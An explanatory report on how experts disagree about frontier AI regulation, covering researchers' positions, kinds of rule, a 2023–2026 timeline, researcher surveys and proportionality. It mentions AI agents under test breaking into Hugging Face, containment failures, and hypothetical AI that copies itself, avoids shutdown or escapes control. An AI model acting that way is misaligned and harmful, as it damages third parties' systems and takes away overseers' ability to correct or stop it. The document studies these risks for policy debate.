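# Expert disagreement about frontier AI regulation and its use in policy

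## The researchers, the rules they argue over and the record so far

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, draft laws and voluntary commitments that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It became a political issue in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and the computer scientists who built the field have argued about it publicly ever since. They disagree on how dangerous these systems are, which rules would be proportionate, and how much evidence lawmakers should have before acting. Legislators and regulators call these scientists as witnesses, appoint them to advisory panels and cite their open letters in support of bills, so their disagreement directly affects which rules become law.

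### The researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. This method, which trains layered neural networks on large amounts of data, underlies today's AI. Forlini (2026) observes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the technology's risks.

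Hinton is professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and a Nobel laureate in physics. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he favours binding rules with international reach. Bengio holds a similar view. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI systems. In September 2026 he said that governments might be close to a turning point on regulation, and pointed to recent safety incidents and warnings from people inside the industry (The News International, *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift*, 2026). A month later both men joined more than 400 scientists in signing an open letter (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). The signatories want an international body to standardise containment, meaning the methods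 that keep an AI system inside its test environment. Developers would report every containment failure to that body, and each failure would eventually be made public.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded and now chairs AMI Labs. He blames the recent incidents on badly built test environments and poor human oversight, and he told Forlini that developers could have prevented all of them. He rejects a slowdown, but not rules as such. In Seoul in October, he said that AI development under suitable safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he worries that large companies could shape regulation to protect themselves from newer competitors.

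Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, sides with Hinton and Bengio. He has long argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. In a December 2026 interview for the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, to Russian roulette.

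Fei-Fei Li is harder to place. She led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection that helped set off the deep-learning boom, and became chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD in November 2026, when it completed its purchase of World Labs, which she had co-founded. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) puts the price at $8.2 billion. Two months earlier, speaking as a Stanford professor, she had said that companies should not be the only judges of their own systems' safety. She wanted independent bodies and universities to set the benchmarks, and government and industry to share responsibility, according to ITHome's *李飞飞谈 AI 安全*. In her view, the dangers of AI, like those of electricity and the steam engine, depend on how people choose to build and govern the technology.

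Andrew Ng, who helped to launch the Google Brain research team and founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, holds views closer to LeCun's. He has argued for years that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. In a September 2026 television interview, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science". In the same interview, he accepted that AI brings real risks, including cyberattacks, and asked for better testing and safeguards.

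Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who did his doctoral research with him there, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to build resilience by strengthening the defences of institutions that an AI system might harm, and they oppose restricting who may build or hold powerful models. They support transparency and incident reporting because both reduce uncertainty without closing off later choices.

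These eight are prominent people, not a representative sample, so they don't show how many researchers hold each view. Company executives also argue in public, often more loudly. According to *To slow down or not?*, a roundup of positions in The Straits Times, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed new safety laws as unnecessary. Executives know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they also stand to gain or lose from any new rules. This account includes them only where researchers respond to them, as LeCun does to Amodei, or where lawmakers cite them.

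### Frontier models and the kinds of rule

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. This definition shifts as the technology improves, but legislators have to say in advance which models a law covers. Most drafters therefore use a training-compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies. Computation is counted in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, uses the same threshold as California, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer can estimate the number of operations before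 training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. But the number is a proxy for what lawmakers care about, because engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation.

The requirements for covered developers vary widely. The lightest is disclosure, which lets a company build what it likes as long as it gives the public or a regulator certain information. This is usually a safety framework (a document setting out the dangers the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them), a report on each new model, and notice of serious incidents. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who reveal problems. The weakness of disclosure rules is that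 a company can describe a danger accurately and go ahead anyway.

A safety-testing rule requires someone to try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model before others come across it. Testers check whether the model can help with biological weapons, is skilled at cyberattacks, or shows signs of loss of control, meaning that it acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Li's objection to leaving testing to the developer applies here. Amodei's draft principles of November 2026 would give the work to government agencies or to third parties that they license, according to a summary by the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

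An outside audit examines the company more than the model. The auditor checks whether staff follow the procedures in the safety framework, which requires access to internal records and people. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, likens Amodei's version to bank supervision, in which examiners work on site. Nat Purser, whose AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because people find it harder to understand why the models act as they do.

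Liability allows people to sue after they have been harmed. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argues that liability is already enough, because a developer whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous claims. This argument holds for harms that a company could pay for, but it does little to address the catastrophes that Hinton, Bengio and Russell worry about, where the damages would exceed any company's assets and there might be no working court to award them. Amodei wants liability alongside regulation, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the rules.

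Licensing requires the developer to get permission first. Parekh reads two of Amodei's principles together as something close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run if the model seemed too capable for its safeguards, even with no imminent danger. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi also found a licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act on a first look at the bill, though it would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

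The last kind of rule limits the pace of development. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter asked for six months without training more powerful systems. Others have suggested a cap on the computation that companies may spend on making models more capable, or a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of this sort for itself. The most restrictive proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. Bills tend to combine several kinds of rule. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for ideas as different as compulsory risk frameworks, kill switches and bans.

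### The record, 2023 to December 2026

- **March 2023:** Bengio and Russell signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of powerful AI systems for at least six months; more than 30,000 people put their names to it.
- **May 2023:** Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- **2023:** Ng told a US Senate forum that such warnings were science fiction, as Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, recalls.
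- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act entered into force, with most of its duties to follow in stages.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **August 2025:** The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply.
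- **September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed.
- **October 2025:** Hinton and Bengio joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, her state's law on frontier models.
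- **20 March 2026:** The White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- **July 2026:** About 700 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by the count in The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), Ng's own newsletter.
- **23 July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act.
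- **August 2026:** The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models.
- **September 2026:** Amodei and Altman called for slower development, and six chief executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump.
- **13 October 2026:** Hinton, Bengio and some 400 others published their letter on containment failures.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, which they take over in January, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record.
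- **19 November 2026:** Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei set out principles for a frontier AI law, and OpenAI's leaders published an essay that named no role for government.
- **Early December 2026:** Sanders urged the Senate to treat AI development as a national emergency, while lawmakers still had no agreed core for a federal bill.

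### The law in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest binding powers. Under the AI Act, every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

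California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and is mainly a disclosure law. Developers above the compute threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. No state official tests a model or approves its release. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, but its main duties start on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier-model law.

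Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. The federal government instead has the White House accord of September 2026, which Altman, Amodei, Huang, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed with Trump. The signatories agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Trump has described the approach as self-policing.

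The state laws also face pressure from Washington. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally needs an act of Congress or a regulation that rests on one. The administration has tried to achieve it by other means, including an executive order in December 2025 and a Federal Trade Commission policy statement. The commission voted in July 2026 to seek comment on the statement, under which federal rules would override some state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, but legislators replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled.

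## What the experts disagree about and how it has been measured

Researchers who argue about the same bill often disagree about different things. One may doubt that today's models are dangerous, while another may expect later models to be dangerous but still think the bill is useless. Surveys and forecasting exercises measure some of these differences well but barely measure others.

### Four kinds of disagreement

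Some of the disagreement is about what today's models can do and why they behave as they do. Tests can settle part of it, but researchers often agree on what happened and explain it differently. For example, LeCun and the scientists who signed the October letter on containment all accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they disagree about whether the break-in is evidence about AI systems in general or about one company's carelessness.

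Experts also disagree about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while LeCun puts it below 1 per cent. Researchers call this estimate p(doom), and there is no standard method for calculating it, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Each person's figure reflects their own judgement about how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope.

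People who agree on all the forecasts can still disagree because their values differ, and experiments can't settle that kind of disagreement. One researcher may find a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable, while another may accept it for the sake of new medicines. They may also rank the dangers differently. If governments let only a few people control the most powerful models, fewer people could lose control of one, but those few would gain power over everyone else. Whether a researcher supports such a policy depends on which of these dangers they fear more.

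Researchers also disagree about whether particular rules would work as intended. An auditor may lack the skill to spot a dangerous model, and a compute threshold may cover harmless models and miss harmful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restriction partly because they doubt that governments could keep powerful models out of the wrong hands for long.

Experts can agree about the size of the risk from AI and disagree about how to regulate it, or the reverse, as an invented example shows. Ruth and Tomas both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, their p(doom), at 5 per cent. Ruth wants a licence for every frontier training run because she thinks no company should impose a risk of that size on everyone else. Tomas dislikes licences because they would leave a few companies and officials in charge of the technology, which he fears more than an accident. He backs compulsory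 outside audits instead. Ines puts the chance at 0.1 per cent but backs the same audits because she worries about fraud and cyberattacks now. Asking the three only for their p(doom) would not reveal that Tomas and Ines agree on policy and Ruth differs.

### What AI researchers expect

The longest-running attempt to count opinions is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered $50 for taking part. Answers came from 2,778 researchers, or 15 per cent.

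In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

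The wording of a question changed the answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different versions to separate the effect of wording from differences between respondents. They gave half the sample specific years and asked how likely it was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by then. They gave the other half probabilities and asked for the corresponding years. The date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second, and combining the two gave 2047. When they asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

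The extinction questions have a similar problem. Respondents asked about extinction from humans failing to control AI systems gave a median of 10 per cent, double the figure for extinction from AI advances of any kind. Failure of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison.

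Each extinction question went to only part of the sample, and no respondent saw them all. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that everyone who completed the survey was asked two questions about such outcomes, and that the medians for all four versions were 5 or 10 per cent. The finding is therefore hard to dismiss as the product of one badly written question, though 5 per cent is not a measurement of the risk. The surveys are more useful for showing how much researchers' answers vary, and how they change when AI Impacts repeats a question in the same words.

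AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers the most recent round. AI Impacts gathered the answers in December 2024, so they predate the incidents of 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The forecast date for a 50 per cent chance that machines outdo people at every task moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042. The corresponding date for all occupations was 2098.

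On the general extinction question, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median that far. The mean is probably the better guide, and it suggests a modest rise in concern. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

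These worried respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current speed. Support for going "much slower" had grown from 5 to 9 per cent since 2023, but it remained a minority view even among people who thought catastrophe quite possible. They agreed far more on safety research, which 72 per cent wanted society to prioritise more. They also worried more often about misinformation than about extinction. Some 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

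Only 10 per cent of the researchers replied, so the views of those who did not matter a great deal. The 51 per cent amount to about 760 people, out of nearly 20,000 to whom AI Impacts wrote. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true share is lower. If busy researchers at frontier companies are more worried and were less likely to reply, it is higher. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about groups they could identify, such as people from one region or career stage, but people who replied may still hold different opinions from people of the same region and career stage who did not.

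An October 2026 poll by the trade publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online after that summer's incidents. Nearly 40 per cent wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what is apparently the same poll but puts the share who want to slow or stop frontier development at more than half. Even if the sample was random, the margin of error with 103 people is about ten points either way. The researchers also disagreed about current systems. About 22 per cent said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Cybernews defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists, while more than half said that reaching it would take a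 fundamental breakthrough.

### Whether the sceptics have missed the argument

One explanation for the spread is that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments for worrying about AI. Field tested this by emailing about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The 111 who replied, again about 10 per cent, rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms.

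The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and tended to expect drives for self-preservation to emerge on their own. The two clusters shared some ground, since 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

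Respondents who knew the safety literature better tended to be more concerned. Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

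The data fit the conclusion that familiarity with AI safety makes people more concerned, but they fit the reverse equally well, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety. The link is also weak, with a correlation of 0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that risks are overstated. That accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. In a small experiment, Field gave respondents one of four short texts on AI to read, and their opinions barely moved. A short text is a mild treatment, though, and a better test would give informed people on both sides weeks to argue.

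### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test in April and May 2023 and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people in two groups of eleven. The "concerned" group were specialists in the subject, recommended by members of the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The "sceptics" were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

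For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Institute calls this method an adversarial collaboration because the two sides work together to find out exactly what they disagree about. It asked them for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

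The median concerned participant's estimate of the probability fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

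The Institute then tested four explanations for the gap.

1. **Poor engagement or misunderstanding.** The Institute found moderate evidence against this. Participants put in between 25 and 100 hours, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Field's suggestion that sceptics lack exposure to the arguments does not fit these sceptics.

2. **Different expectations for the next few years.** If this were the cause, events by 2030 should bring the two sides together. The participants therefore searched for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage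 points to about 21.5. That is roughly a twentieth of the disagreement.

3. **Different expectations for the long run.** Here the evidence was substantial, and the two groups turned out to be closer than they looked. Asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the concerned group gave a median of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30. Both groups also thought it very likely (88 and 90 per cent) that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

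4. **Different views of the world in general.** The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent one, such as humans, has often wiped out others. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting anything.

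Simple arithmetic shows why even a good crux changes people's estimates so little. The Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and gives some event a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these average to the starting figure (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1). The event would therefore more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it far below 20 per cent.

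The remaining disagreement was about how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would stay difficult even for a very capable AI, and how well society will respond. To be persuaded, the concerned participants mostly wanted to see progress, or the lack of it, in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to such a demonstration than anything the participants could have seen in 2023, although attacking another company's computers is not the same as resisting shutdown.

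Some sceptics thought the gap mattered little for policy. One said governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high. This real example resembles that of Ines and Tomas, who disagree about risk but support the same audits.

The 22 participants are too few to represent the field, and the Institute picked them because they disagreed. Nearly all the sceptics were general forecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists, so nobody can tell from this design whether the gap comes from knowledge of AI, forecasting habits, or the social circles the Institute recruited from. The participants thought their circles mattered, since one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

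### Forecasts that have come due

Shorter-term forecasts can be checked much sooner than forecasts for 2100. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same concrete questions about AI to specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute scores their answers over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

Several questions in the round that opened on 20 April 2026 concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median specialist expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups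 forecast between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart on 8 May, before the round closed, so many panellists had probably answered without seeing that result.

The panellists' forecasts differ widely around the median. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a commentator on technology, reports an earlier round in which panellists forecast what share of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter said 50 per cent and the least optimistic quarter said 10 per cent. He also repeats a figure that the Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected, a "23 per cent chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panellists had estimated what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone who gives that scenario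 a 10 per cent chance can expect 23 per cent of colleagues to choose it. The Institute restored the original wording after a critic pointed out the error, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The Institute's earlier forecasts have tended to underestimate AI abilities. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters gave an AI system an average 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave an average of 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

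This is a good reason to discount slow forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 both expected very capable AI within the century and disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics who expected AI to advance too slowly may still be right that people would keep control of it.

### Agreement and division over rules

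None of these exercises covers regulation in detail. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this for one type of rule, the threshold, in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They define a threshold as a point set in advance above which developers must take extra precautions. It can refer to training compute, a model's capabilities, or the estimated probability and severity of harm. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts in government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 of them rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

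Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average score of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also wanted thresholds that authorities can enforce (1.46). They disagreed most with the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), but on average they did not want governments to do it alone either (−0.42). Most thought that a company should report when one of its systems crosses a threshold.

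Survey respondents' answers varied most on whether any threshold should refer to training compute, the measure most drafters rely on. Many accepted it as a first filter that is easy to check, while many objected that developers can get around it and that it soon goes out of date. Respondents broadly agreed that compute alone should never decide whether a system is unacceptably dangerous. They were also divided over whether a model's abilities should ever trigger a pause in its development, and whether open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, should have separate thresholds.

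Some of these splits were between respondents from companies and everyone else. Company respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. They were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). A conflict of interest would explain this pattern, but so would practical knowledge of how poorly compute predicts danger. The comparison may also rest on very few people, since the company averages that Schuett and colleagues report are all multiples of one-twelfth, as they would be if twelve people had answered.

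The survey's design also favors thresholds. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that asking 98 questions about them may have suggested that they are. The results show what people who follow AI policy want from thresholds, assuming there will be some.

Other evidence comes from two groups of authors who wrote down what they agree on. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years and possibly escaping human control. In November 2025, some of its authors published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system, if it arrived soon, would not be normal at all.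 They also agreed that nobody has solved how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI should therefore not control critical systems. They supported transparency, audits and incident reporting, and wanted governments to be able to track what happens inside AI companies.

The authors still disagree about how soon strong AGI will arrive and how much a government should restrict before it does. Nobody needs to settle the date to support reporting and audits, because both sides expect to learn something from them. The forecasts do matter for a ban or a pause, because only an early and dangerous arrival would justify the drawbacks. The statement reflects the views of a handful of authors who were willing to look for common ground, so it doesn't show how many other researchers would sign it.

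### Who counts as an expert

Every figure above depends on how the respondents were chosen. AI Impacts counts anyone who has recently published at one of six venues as an expert. This criterion is clear and hard to manipulate, but it leaves out specialists in biological weapons, cybersecurity, economics or law, who may know more than a machine-learning researcher about how an AI system could cause mass harm and how a regulation would work. It also under-represents the frontier companies, which publish less and less at those venues, as Portfolio notes. Publishing on AI also doesn't train people to make predictions, and Grace and colleagues say that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting.

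Estimates of AI risk can differ tenfold between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 per cent among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, who were asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question beforehand. The median among the researchers of 2023 was 5 per cent. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. A milder version of the same effect may operate among safety researchers, many of whom chose their field because they thought the danger was serious. Selection can also lower estimates, since a person who thinks that AI is very dangerous may decide against a career in building it and never appear in a survey of AI authors.

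The choice of question matters as much. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts medians, because a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fake news day to day. Definitions of catastrophe also vary. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts, in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless developers and governments add safeguards. That study counts $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, which a severe cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. The 10 per cent figures from this study and AI Impacts therefore measure different risks.

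Surveys also show how many researchers hold a view, but not whose reasons are better. If a thousand researchers took their estimates from the same few famous colleagues, their agreement would add little to what those colleagues had already said. None of these studies measures how many researchers support licensing, liability or a pause. Legislators are more likely to need that number than a p(doom), which is a weak basis for policy anyway. The researchers best placed to judge the newest models work inside the companies that build them. A survey that reached more of them would draw on more first-hand knowledge, but also on the views of more people whose pay depends on how the public sees the technology.

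## Proportionality and the dispute over California's SB 1047

Much of the argument over frontier AI rules is about whether a particular rule fits the danger. European law has a formal three-step test for this, called proportionality. The steps help sort out the dispute over SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, because its critics made several different complaints. Some thought the bill would not make anyone safer, others that a lighter rule would work as well, and others that its burdens would outweigh its benefits.

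### The three steps

Proportionality requires a rule to be suitable to its aim, no more restrictive than necessary, and not clearly more burdensome than beneficial. It binds EU institutions, so the European Commission must respect it when ordering a developer to test a model. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) describe how a regulator could apply it to such tests. Several of them work at the Commission's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They point out that earlier work on evidence-based policy, such as *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* by Bommasani, Arora, Li, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), left open how much testing a regulator can legally justify.

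A rule is suitable if it makes a real contribution to a legitimate aim. It is necessary if a less restrictive rule would not work as well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Suppose a town wants to protect children who cross a busy road to school. Banning red cars would be unsuitable, because a car's colour does not affect the danger. Closing the road would be unnecessary if a crossing guard could keep the children just as safe. A tunnel might be the only way to remove the danger completely, but a €20 million tunnel for three pupils would not be balanced.

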